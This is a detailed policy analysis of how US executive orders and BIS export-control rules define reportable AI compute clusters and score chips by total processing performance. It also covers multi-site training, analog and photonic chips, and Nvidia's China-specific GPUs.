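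In practice, training on a wafer-scale cluster also depends on a fast external network, because the weights come from outside the wafers. For a model the size of Jais 2, each wafer receives the 140 billion bytes of weights twice per training step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Over a single 100 Gbit/s link, the two deliveries would take 22 seconds in total. A wafer running at a fifth of the advertised speed would finish its computation in two seconds, since its share of a batch in the earlier Jais 2 example was about 120,000 tokens, which requires about 5 × 10^16 operations.

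Cerebras's previous machine, the CS-2, has twelve Ethernet ports of 100 Gbit/s each. Together they could deliver the weights in just under two seconds, which would roughly keep pace with the arithmetic. Their combined bandwidth of 1,200 Gbit/s is well above the order's figure, but each port only equals it. As with Amazon's GPU servers, the classification depends on whether the figure applies to each port or to the total, which has little to do with the CS-2's unusual design.

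### One training run at several sites

The condition that all the machines be in one data centre was out of date almost at once. In December 2023, five weeks after the order, Google disclosed in its technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, across multiple data centres. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre so they could work on the same training jobs.

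Limited electricity is a strong reason to spread a cluster across several sites. The contribution to the IEEE study group repeats a Microsoft engineer's complaint that putting more than 100,000 H100s in a single state would bring down the power grid. That is also the size of a reportable cluster on the dense 16-bit reading. Much larger sites have since been built, often with their own power plants, but developers' demand for power has grown too. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI concluded that a training run drawing 10 gigawatts could feasibly be spread over about two dozen sites linked by thousands of kilometres of fibre.

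The required link speed depends on how often the sites exchange corrections. For the earlier model of 100 billion weights, one full set of 16-bit corrections is 1,600 gigabits. If every site holds a full copy of the model and each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging corrections at every step requires about 160 Gbit/s in each direction. That would be a lot for an office, but a large cloud company's long-distance cables carry many thousands of gigabits per second. The delay is also tolerable, because light travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs divided between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at 96% of the speed of a single site.

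Developers can also have sites exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites pool their accumulated changes. If the sites in the example exchanged changes every 100 steps, they would need an average of 1.6 Gbit/s, and shortening each number from 16 bits to 4 would reduce that to 0.4 Gbit/s. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes a part at a time while training continues. Its developers tested it on models of at most a few billion parameters and reported similar quality to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

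No one has yet trained a frontier model over slow links. The largest training run over the ordinary internet that its developers have described in detail produced Covenant-72B (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of the American one. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that DiLoCo's results improve predictably with model size, but their largest model had 10 billion parameters. For now, a company that trains a frontier model across several sites will probably use fast private fibre.

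Under the order, neither of two sites with 60,000 H100s each would have had to be reported as a cluster if the speed limit is read as counting dense 16-bit operations, although together they exceed it by almost a fifth. A model trained there with more than 10^26 operations would still have had to be reported, because the order set separate reporting requirements for models and clusters.

A separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies had no such backup. It directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring these companies to report when a foreign customer trains a model that could help in malicious cyber activity. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer who divided the run between two smaller sites would have avoided the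 reporting requirement regardless of the model's size.

Faster chips reduce this problem but create another. When 2,900 Rubin chips are enough to reach 10^20, any site that contributes substantially to a frontier run will exceed the limit by itself. Many sites that contribute nothing to frontier runs will exceed it too, so the government would receive reports about ordinary corporate data centres.

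### The 2024 proposal

BIS's proposal of September 2024 changed the network and location conditions. As published in the Federal Register, it would have covered machines connected at more than 300 Gbit/s, in one data centre or several, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity". It also specified that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. It counted "computational operations" of any kind, as New York's original bill later did. It still did not name a bit length, so an H100 cluster could become reportable at either 50,500 or 101,000 chips, depending on which length is used.

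A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it planned to acquire or develop such a cluster in the next six months, and then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The proposal gives no specific reason for either change, only a general expectation that the department will update its conditions as technology advances. The network figure was likely raised because 100 Gbit/s had become common for ordinary cloud servers, while new AI clusters used 400. Measured port by port, the change would have excluded clusters of A100s, which typically had 200 Gbit/s ports, but this would have had little effect because reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits would take about 320,000 A100s. The change would also have exempted the 100 Gbit/s cards in Amazon's H100 servers by a wider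 margin.

Removing the location condition closed the gap for companies such as Google and Microsoft, but it left the network condition to decide where a cluster ends. Read literally, that condition is then too broad in one case and too narrow in another. Suppose two sites with 50,000 GPUs each share a single 400 Gbit/s link. They form one cluster because the link is fast enough, although it provides only 8 megabits per second for each GPU at a site. On the same reading, a cloud company's entire worldwide network might be one cluster. Two sites that train a model together with DiLoCo over a 10 Gbit/s link, by contrast, remain separate. (The proposed regulation itself still refers to "data center networking", and a company could argue that a cable between cities is not that.)

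The comments did not help BIS with these problems. Neither CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) nor SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) mentioned the network speed or the missing location condition. Both trade associations objected mainly to quarterly reports. They thought BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 333 for each of 15 companies, was far too low. They wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year.

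Both associations asked for consistent ways to measure compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers. SIIA described these as principles for calculating how much compute models require, which differs from the theoretical speed of a cluster. The associations also asked what owners must do about a cluster they have already reported and still run. The question is sensible because a cluster, unlike a training run, may operate for years, and the proposal defined the reportable activity as acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster.

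The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, rejected the whole approach and argued for thresholds based on a model's performance. That might work better for models, but a cluster can't be tested for dangerous capabilities, so a government that wants to know about capacity before anyone uses it still needs some measure of the hardware.

### Supercomputers in 41,600 cubic feet

American export controls had already defined a large computer by its speed and the space it occupies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised an October 2022 rule that restricted, among other things, exports for use in supercomputers in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is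 enough space for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

The definition specifies bit lengths, which removes most of the ambiguity in the order. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them make a supercomputer, and they fit in fewer than 50 racks with four servers each. The limit is far lower than the order's because the definition also has to cover machines for scientific work, such as simulating nuclear weapons.

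However, the chosen formats suit scientific computing better than AI. Nvidia's B300, a GPU designed for AI, performs only a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a cluster would need about 80,000 of them to reach the 64-bit limit, though fewer than 3,000 would reach the 32-bit limit. NorthPole's matrix circuits handle only integers of 8 bits or fewer, so they would not count toward either limit, however many cards a cluster had. The same is true of analog arrays. A designer who removed the 32-bit and 64-bit circuits from an AI chip would lose little training speed and could build a cluster of any size outside the definition. The separate controls on chips would still apply to the components.

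The volume limit serves the same purpose as the order's network and location conditions. Machines packed closely together usually have fast connections, and an inspector can measure a room more easily than a network. Distant computers linked over the internet fall outside the definition unless those at one site are fast enough by themselves. This makes sense for the scientific simulations that supercomputers traditionally run, because the processors often have to exchange data thousands of times a second. AI training that exchanges data between sites only occasionally does not need such frequent communication, so the volume limit is a less reliable guide for AI than for the machines it was meant for.

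### The 2026 threshold for remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could legally rent them in a third country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that exemption, but its licence requirement applies only if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese or other covered companies.

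Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. The AI Diffusion Rule had used the same unit for a different purpose. One provision allowed a customer to receive chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

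| Definition | Speed | H100s at the limit | Network | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, export controls | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 | 1,500 | No speed given | 41,600 cubic feet |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | 25,300 to 101,000 | Over 100 Gbit/s | One data centre |
| 2024 BIS proposal | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | 50,500 to 101,000 | Over 300 Gbit/s | No condition |
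| November 2026 rule | Over 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | No speed given | One data centre or several linked ones |

The threshold is low for training. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than it took to train Jais 2. They would need over ten years to reach 10^26. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models, and a cluster this size could run a large model for many users at once.

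TPP handles number formats better than the order did because it multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16. Rubin's score still varies, from about 64,000 at 16 bits to 140,000 at 8 bits or at 4 bits in training, and BIS uses the highest. At 140,000 per chip, exceeding the threshold takes 86 chips, so a rack of 72 would stay below it at about 10.1 million. If BIS instead accepted Nvidia's 4-bit inference speed, each chip would score 200,000 and the same rack would exceed the threshold at 14.4 million. The choice of speed rating therefore determines whether a data centre can offer a Chinese customer a whole rack without a licence.

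Because TPP measures speed, the threshold also does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one who rents 700 for three years does not, despite getting over 130 times as much computing. If BIS wanted to restrict total computing, it could limit chip-hours weighted by TPP, since cloud companies already bill by the hour.

The rule defines the network by its purpose, where the order used its speed. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres count as linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This suits multi-site training much better than a figure in gigabits, because sites that work as one are covered whatever the speed of the link. A cloud company could not escape the rule by placing 500 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings.

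How the rule applies is less clear when the customer creates the link. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and uses DiLoCo to train one model on all 3,500. Each provider supplies a TPP of about 11.1 million, just under the threshold, and may not know about the others. The data centres replicate the model's weights, but only because of the customer's software, and their owners don't share resources or balance workloads. The licence requirement would also apply only if an exporter knew about the arrangement. A rule about data centres is poorly suited to covering this case, and a limit on each customer's total rentals would require providers to share information about their customers.

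The reverse question is whether to combine the capacity that several Chinese customers rent in one data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If two customers each rent 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold, but their combined score of about 15.8 million does. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity among the main issues that companies should consider commenting on.

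The requirement also covers only hardware that BIS already lists as advanced, chiefly the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090. A data centre could install 10,000 chips that score 1,500 each, below the level of those entries, and supply a total of 15 million without needing a licence under this provision. A photonic or neuromorphic machine outside the entries would not trigger the requirement either, regardless of its capabilities. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, because it does not consider them a comparable threat. These systems often run on the same GPUs as language models, so a provider cannot tell them apart by measuring the hardware and has to find out what its customer is computing.

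## Total processing performance: how a chip is scored

The remote-access rule relies on entry 3A090, which covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" whose total processing performance (TPP) reaches certain thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined TPP in October 2023 and has since amended the entry and renumbered the notes. Its January 2026 licensing rule still relies on the definition but cites it as Technical Note 2 instead of Note 1.

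### The formula and its notes

The 2023 text calculates the score like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates (MACs) the chip could theoretically perform per second, in trillions. Each MAC counts as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs counts as a 16-bit chip. The bit length of the running total, often 32, does not affect the score.

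An H100 has 528 circuits for matrix multiplication, each completing 512 MACs on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, they complete about 495 trillion MACs per second, or 989 trillion operations, since each MAC counts as two. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 generates text faster because it combines the same processor with more and faster memory, but its TPP is also about 15,800 because TPP doesn't measure memory.

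If a chip handles several number formats, BIS uses whichever gives the highest score. The H100 would score only about 4,300 at 64 bits, so Nvidia could bring it below the main threshold of 4,800 if it could choose the format. For the chip's speed, BIS uses the highest figure claimed in the manufacturer's brochures.

The instruction to add up all processing units is less clear. A GPU has ordinary arithmetic circuits as well as matrix circuits. On AMD's MI325X, the matrix circuits score about 20,900 and the ordinary ones would score about 5,200, for a sum of about 26,000. But the January 2026 rule gives the MI325X as an example of a chip below 21,000, so BIS evidently doesn't add the two.

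### The thresholds

The consequences of a score depend on whether the manufacturer designs or markets the chip for data centres. For middling scores, they also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area.

| TPP | Chips for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Covered by the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a | Covered, but the exporter may be able to notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |
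| 2,400 to 4,800 | Depends on performance density | Not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Depends on performance density; the minimum is higher | Not covered |
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered |

The 4,800 threshold dates from the original controls of October 2022, when the A100 was the standard GPU for training large models. BIS very probably chose it to cover the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992, 4% above the threshold.

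The January 2026 threshold of 21,000 is also close to the score of an existing GPU, the MI325X, which is less than 1% below it. The H200 is about a quarter below the threshold, while Nvidia's B200, the next generation after the H200, scores about 36,000. Chips below the threshold qualify for the easier review of exports to China and Macau if their memory bandwidth is also below a set limit.

New kinds of hardware may not qualify for the easier review. According to the rule's summary, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Under this requirement, a photonic chip launched in 2027 with a score of 5,000 would face a presumption of denial, although the much faster H200 does not. The regulation's own conditions don't include the requirement, so it is unclear whether officials would apply it.

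The formula gives these scores for some of the machines already described:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM NorthPole | 399 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,200 | 8 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |

NorthPole's total processing performance is close to the lowest threshold, but the chip is large, so its performance density is too low for the entry to cover it.

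### Checking a claimed score

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rely on brochures when a manufacturer wants to advertise a chip's speed, but a company designing a chip for a forbidden customer has an incentive to understate it. In its January 2025 rule on chip factories, BIS warned that such companies may misstate a chip's performance and that the factory may be unable to tell. The contract may forbid the factory to analyse the design file, and even with the file the performance can be hard to work out. A different company may also package the chip later, and if it joined two dies that scored 2,500 each, the product would score 5,000. BIS therefore told factories to start from features they can check more easily, such as the process node and the number of transistors.

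The January 2026 rule adds a laboratory test to check that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It can time a large matrix multiplication, but the measured speed is only a lower bound on what the chip can do. To establish the theoretical peak, the laboratory also needs to know how many circuits the chip has, how fast their clock can run, and whether software has switched any of them off.

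### Why the formula includes bit length

A GPU is faster with shorter numbers because the same wires can deliver more of them per clock cycle. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels this gain. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 4,800 either way. If BIS had measured speed in a single format, designers could have left that format out of their chips, as they could with the 64-bit circuits that count towards a supercomputer.

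The weighting counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. This fairly measures how much data the chip handles, but not how much the operation contributes to training. Training a model takes the same number of operations at any bit length. If 4-bit training produces nearly as good a model, as Nvidia's experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model suggests, each 4-bit operation contributes almost as much to training as a 16-bit one.

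The 4,800 threshold therefore allows more operations per second as developers adopt shorter number formats. A chip just below it can perform up to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but 1,200 trillion at 4 bits, which is more than an H100 performs at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, a thousand such chips would take over two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits, and about eight months at 4 bits.

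The design of new chips partly offsets this. Multiplying two 16-digit binary numbers by hand takes 256 single-digit products, while multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes 16. Circuits for short numbers are therefore much smaller, and a designer who concentrates on them can more than double the speed each time the bit length is halved. Rubin, for example, is over four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its 8-bit score is more than double its 16-bit score. Because BIS uses the higher score, a manufacturer cannot escape the threshold by specialising in short formats. But a customer who still trains at 16 bits gets less than half the performance that Rubin's score implies.

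### Scoring an analog array

The formula is easy to apply to analog compute-in-memory once someone has chosen a bit length. A hypothetical array of 1,024 by 1,024 memory cells that finishes a pass in 100 nanoseconds performs 1,048,576 MACs per pass and makes 10 million passes per second, or about 10.5 trillion MACs per second. If its inputs count as 8-bit numbers, the array scores 2 × 10.5 × 8, or about 168, and a chip needs 29 such arrays to reach 4,800. If they count as 4-bit numbers, the array scores about 84 and the chip needs 58.

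Those 29 arrays would hold only about 30 million weights, too few for a large language model. On a GPU, the designer decides separately how much memory and how much arithmetic to include. In an analog array, every cell both stores a weight and multiplies by it, so the score rises with storage capacity. With one cell per weight, a chip that held the 3-billion-parameter model IBM ran on NorthPole would need about 2,860 arrays and would score 480,000, as much as 30 H100s combined.

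That figure greatly exaggerates what the chip could do. When the chip generated text for one user, each layer of the model would have to wait for the previous one, so most of the arrays would be idle at any moment. The chip would also be poorly suited to training, because its cells are hard to rewrite precisely, and it could not run an advanced model, which needs far more than 3 billion parameters. The formula would therefore restrict a chip that the controls are not meant to cover.

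The designer could lower the score by sharing the converters that turn currents into numbers. If each converter served eight columns in turn, a pass would take about eight times as long, and an array would score 21. The formula works as intended here, because the chip would be slower.

### The bit length of a voltage

Exporters can ask BIS for a ruling but normally classify their own products, so the manufacturer of an analog chip would be the first to assign it a bit length. The definition refers to the inputs to the multiplication. In an analog array, these are a voltage and a conductance, and neither has digits.

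The manufacturer could choose among several figures for bit length. The converter that produces the voltage might handle 8 bits, a cell might hold 16 distinguishable levels (4 bits), and noise might leave 5 or 6 reliable bits in the result. The definition uses the largest bit length among the inputs, which suggests using the converter's 8 bits. But BIS's assumption about brochures applies only to the rate of MACs, so a manufacturer could advertise 8-bit converters to its customers and still argue for a lower figure on an export form.

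The question is harder still for arrays that take in an 8-bit number one binary digit at a time, over eight passes. An official could count every pass as a full set of MACs with 8-bit weights and give the example array a score of 168, or count only finished multiplications, an eighth as many, and give it 21. The first count follows the wording about the largest input, while the second reflects the work the user gets.

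An optical chip could cross the main threshold with a single mesh. A 256-by-256 mesh that accepted new inputs 10 billion times a second would perform about 655 trillion MACs per second. It would score about 10,500 at 8 bits and 5,200 at 4 bits, but 3,900 if the manufacturer persuaded BIS that noise left only 3 usable bits. So far the question has not mattered in practice. Lightmatter's photonic processor scores about 1,050 at the 16 bits its developers state, below every threshold in 3A090.

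Bit length can be debatable even on a GPU. Nvidia's TensorFloat-32 format occupies 32 bits in memory, but the multiplying circuits use only 19 of them. In this format, the H100 would score about 15,800 if the bit length is counted as 32 and 9,400 if it is counted as 19. The choice doesn't affect the chip's overall score, because the H100 reaches 15,800 in other formats anyway. An analog chip, however, may not have any format with an undisputed bit length.

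BIS could settle most of these cases with a note that defines bit length as the resolution of the converters that supply the inputs. Data sheets usually list that figure, and a laboratory could test it. This definition would overstate what noisy chips can do, but exporters and officials would at least get the same score.

### A chip that only adds

A chip built for certain language models could leave out multipliers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers released a language model with 2 billion parameters whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. To multiply an input by one of these weights, a chip only has to subtract the input from the running total, skip it or add it.

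If a chip without multipliers performed 1,000 trillion steps per second on 8-bit inputs, its exporter could argue for a score of zero, because the chip has no multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) to count and no multiplication inputs to set the bit length. An official could reply that the chip still computes D = A × B + C, with A limited to three values, and that the definition refers to a "computation", not a type of circuit. The score would then be 2 × 1,000 × 8, or 16,000, slightly more than an H100's.

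The official has the better argument, because a GPU running the same model would get credit for a MAC at each step. But the same reasoning could cover too many chips, since any addition is a MAC that multiplies by 1. BIS would need to exclude chips that add numbers for other purposes, such as counting network traffic.

Such a chip would mainly run trained models. Training changes weights by amounts too small to record with three values, so the Microsoft researchers kept more precise copies of the weights during training.

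### What counts as a digital processing unit

A chip must have "one or more digital processing units" before it is scored. A photonic or analog chip does its main work without digital logic but almost always includes digital circuits to schedule the work and handle the results. Whether these circuits bring the chip under the entry depends on how one reads that requirement.

On one reading, the digital units alone must reach the threshold. An optical chip with a mesh that scores 10,500 and a control processor that scores 5 would then fall outside the entry. On the other reading, a single digital unit of any size brings the chip within the entry, and the score covers everything on the chip. The technical notes support the second reading, because they define the total as the sum of the scores of "each processing unit on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". An exporter could argue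 that a circuit that only schedules work is a controller, not a processing unit.

BIS also attached a note listing the kinds of chip the entry includes. It names neural processors, in-memory processors, accelerators and application-specific integrated circuits. This is the best evidence that BIS did not mean to limit the entry to GPUs. The note leaves little room to dispute that the entry covers a digital design such as NorthPole, or a memory chip with small digital processors beside its cells.

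The list is weaker evidence about analog chips. "In-memory processors" could mean only the digital kind, and a list of examples does not obviously override the word "digital" in the entry itself. The list does not name optical processors, but it refers to another entry whose examples of integrated circuits include optical ones. A photonic chip is therefore an integrated circuit for this purpose, and "accelerator" describes it well. The exporter's remaining argument would be that the chip has no digital processing unit.

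Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain these chips, and a note to the entry defines computers to include analog and hybrid ones. The computer must still contain a chip that meets the limit in 3A090.a, so the note doesn't settle whether an analog chip can meet it. An official could read the note as a sign that BIS wanted to cover analog machines in general. An exporter could argue the opposite, that BIS would have written "analog" in 3A090.a too if it had wanted to cover analog chips.

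A chip that escaped 3A090 might still fall under the less restrictive entry 3A991.p, which has no requirement of a digital unit and starts at 8 trillion operations per second. A single array from the earlier example performs 21 trillion. That entry restricts exports to far fewer countries, however, and does not by itself require a licence for China. (Older entries cover neural and optical computers separately.)

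BIS could remove the doubt by deleting the word "digital". It would then have to define bit length for analog signals, because the entry would cover more chips that have no bit length.

### Chips not designed or marketed for data centres

Entry 3A090 does not apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 if its manufacturer neither designs nor markets it for data centres. The exemption keeps most graphics cards, laptop processors and car chips out of the licensing system.

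Whether a chip is restricted can depend more on how it is marketed than on the chip itself. Nvidia uses the same die in the L4, a low-power GPU for data centres, and in the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a card for gamers. The L4 scores about 1,900, which is enough to bring it under the strictest paragraph because the die is so small. The gaming card scores about 2,600 but is exempt. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software forbids most use in data centres, which supports classifying the card as a gaming product, but a buyer abroad could ignore the licence.

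The exemption ends above a score of 4,800, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, another gaming card, scores about 5,300. Instead of applying for a licence to ship such a card to China, however, an exporter can notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it may go ahead. In April 2024 BIS specified that the notification must include technical details, such as the TPP and performance density, and a data sheet or other document that shows what the chip was designed for and how the manufacturer markets it. Officials can therefore compare the exporter's account with what the manufacturer tells its customers. Nvidia avoided the procedure with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

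For unusual hardware, the exemption may matter more than the definition of a digital unit. Many makers of analog and neuromorphic chips sell them for cameras, hearing aids and other small devices. A camera chip with 28 of the arrays in the example would score about 4,700 and need no licence under 3A090. If the manufacturer began to advertise the same chip for servers, it could need a licence, depending on its performance density.

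Chip factories must apply a presumption to certain advanced chips that also covers marketing, so they cannot simply accept a designer's word that a chip is not for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

### Adding up the scores of many chips

TPP was a test for single chips, but BIS now uses it as a unit of computing power. Under the August 2026 text of the regulations, as posted on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in each export item. An order of 1,000 H100s, for example, has a total TPP of 15.8 million.

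The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed most countries about 790 million TPP over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chips approved under a licence would count against the host country's allocation unless the company had a special status with its own allocation. One of the rule's licence exceptions required exporters to notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP or more, equal to about 200 H100s, according to a summary on JD Supra. BIS never enforced the rule but kept the unit, and the January 2026 cap on shipments to China and Macau applies to the total TPP of those shipments. If Americans had bought 100,000 H200s, up to 50,000 could go to China, with a combined score of about 790 million TPP, as much as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years.

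A total in TPP is more informative than a count of chips because it accounts for differences between old and new GPUs. But it is a good measure of a country's capacity to train models only if the chips are similar. A hundred Groq 3 LPUs total 960,000 TPP, as much as 61 H100s, but together they have less memory than one H100. A country that imported 1,650 of the analog chips with 3 billion cells would use up an allocation of 790 million TPP without gaining the ability to train a large model. The total also excludes chips that a country makes for itself.

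Uncertainty about each chip's score also matters more when scores are added up. For a single chip, an uncertain score matters only if the possible values fall on different sides of a threshold, so Cerebras's unpublished dense speed does not affect the status of its processor. Under the remote-access limit of 12 million, however, a data centre could serve a Chinese customer without a licence using up to six of these processors if each scored 2 million, or up to 60 if each scored 200,000.

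## Interconnect limits and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a single chip, but training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. BIS has therefore paired TPP with a second measure. In 2022 this was the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and in 2023 BIS replaced it with performance per square millimetre of chip area. Both times, Nvidia designed chips that stayed just outside the controls.

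### The 600-gigabyte test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 entry covered a chip only if it had a score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The rate included both directions and every connection except those to volatile memory, such as HBM. A slower chip also met the transfer-rate requirement if someone could reprogram it to reach 600.

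The links on Nvidia's A100 carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so this number, like the 4,800, seems to come from that chip. The condition made sense for GPUs because when engineers split a matrix among eight of them, each computes part of the result, and they must exchange these parts many times per training step.

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by missing either one. In November 2022, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune described the A800, a version of the A100 for China with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so.

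Nvidia then did the same with the H100. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* cites a Reuters source who said the H800's links ran at about half the H100's speed, and gives that speed as 300 gigabytes per second. However, the H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, so half would be 450, and DeepSeek later gave the H800's figure as 400.

Slower links are a fairly small handicap for buyers. If a training run spends a tenth of its time waiting for the links between GPUs, the waiting takes 1.5 times as long on A800s and 2.25 times as long on H800s, which lengthens the run by 5% and 12.5% respectively. To bring the H100 below a score of 4,800 instead of slowing its links, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by 70%.

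Software can recover part of the loss. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published its methods in 2024 and 2025. Its engineers avoided splitting individual matrices among GPUs during training because that puts the most traffic on the links. They also sent each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for communication.

The transfer test suited wafer-scale machines even less. The network ports of Cerebras's CS-2 carry a total of 300 gigabytes per second across both directions, half the limit. If the wafer had no faster connections of its own, the 2022 entry did not cover one of the most powerful processors on the market.

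### Performance per square millimetre

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It removed the transfer test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on their scores alone, and added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

(BIS's reply to one public comment says that the revised entry keeps the transfer rate, but the published thresholds do not include one. The less restrictive entry 3A991.p still covers chips that transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second, whatever their arithmetic speed. It probably covers Lightmatter's Passage M1000, which moves about 14,000 and does no arithmetic.)

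Density is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called this a "chiplet workaround". If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would score about 4,000 and escape a limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the H100's. The entry therefore combines the two figures:

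| TPP | Density for the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a | Density for the milder paragraph, 3A090.b |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered |

A designer could still split the H100 into ten chips, each scoring just under 1,600. The rules would not cover these chips at any performance density, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many of them.

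BIS does not explain how it derived the 5.92 threshold. The A100's performance density is 4,992 divided by 826, or about 6.04, which is 2% above the threshold, so BIS probably chose this number, too, to fit the A100.

### The H20 and the 2023 thresholds

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with many of its circuits switched off. It reportedly performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368.

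| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,900 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| NorthPole | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | None |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its performance density is 9% below 3.2, the minimum density that applies to chips below that TPP. Another 4 trillion operations per second would have raised its TPP to 2,400, where the minimum density drops to 1.6, and 3A090.b would have covered it.

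The H20 falls outside 3A090.b partly because its unused circuits count as area. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to count the whole of a logic die, including any SRAM on it. If Nvidia had designed a 500-square-millimetre die with the same speed, its performance density would have been 4.7 and 3A090.b would have applied. The smaller chip would have been cheaper to make and no better at training.

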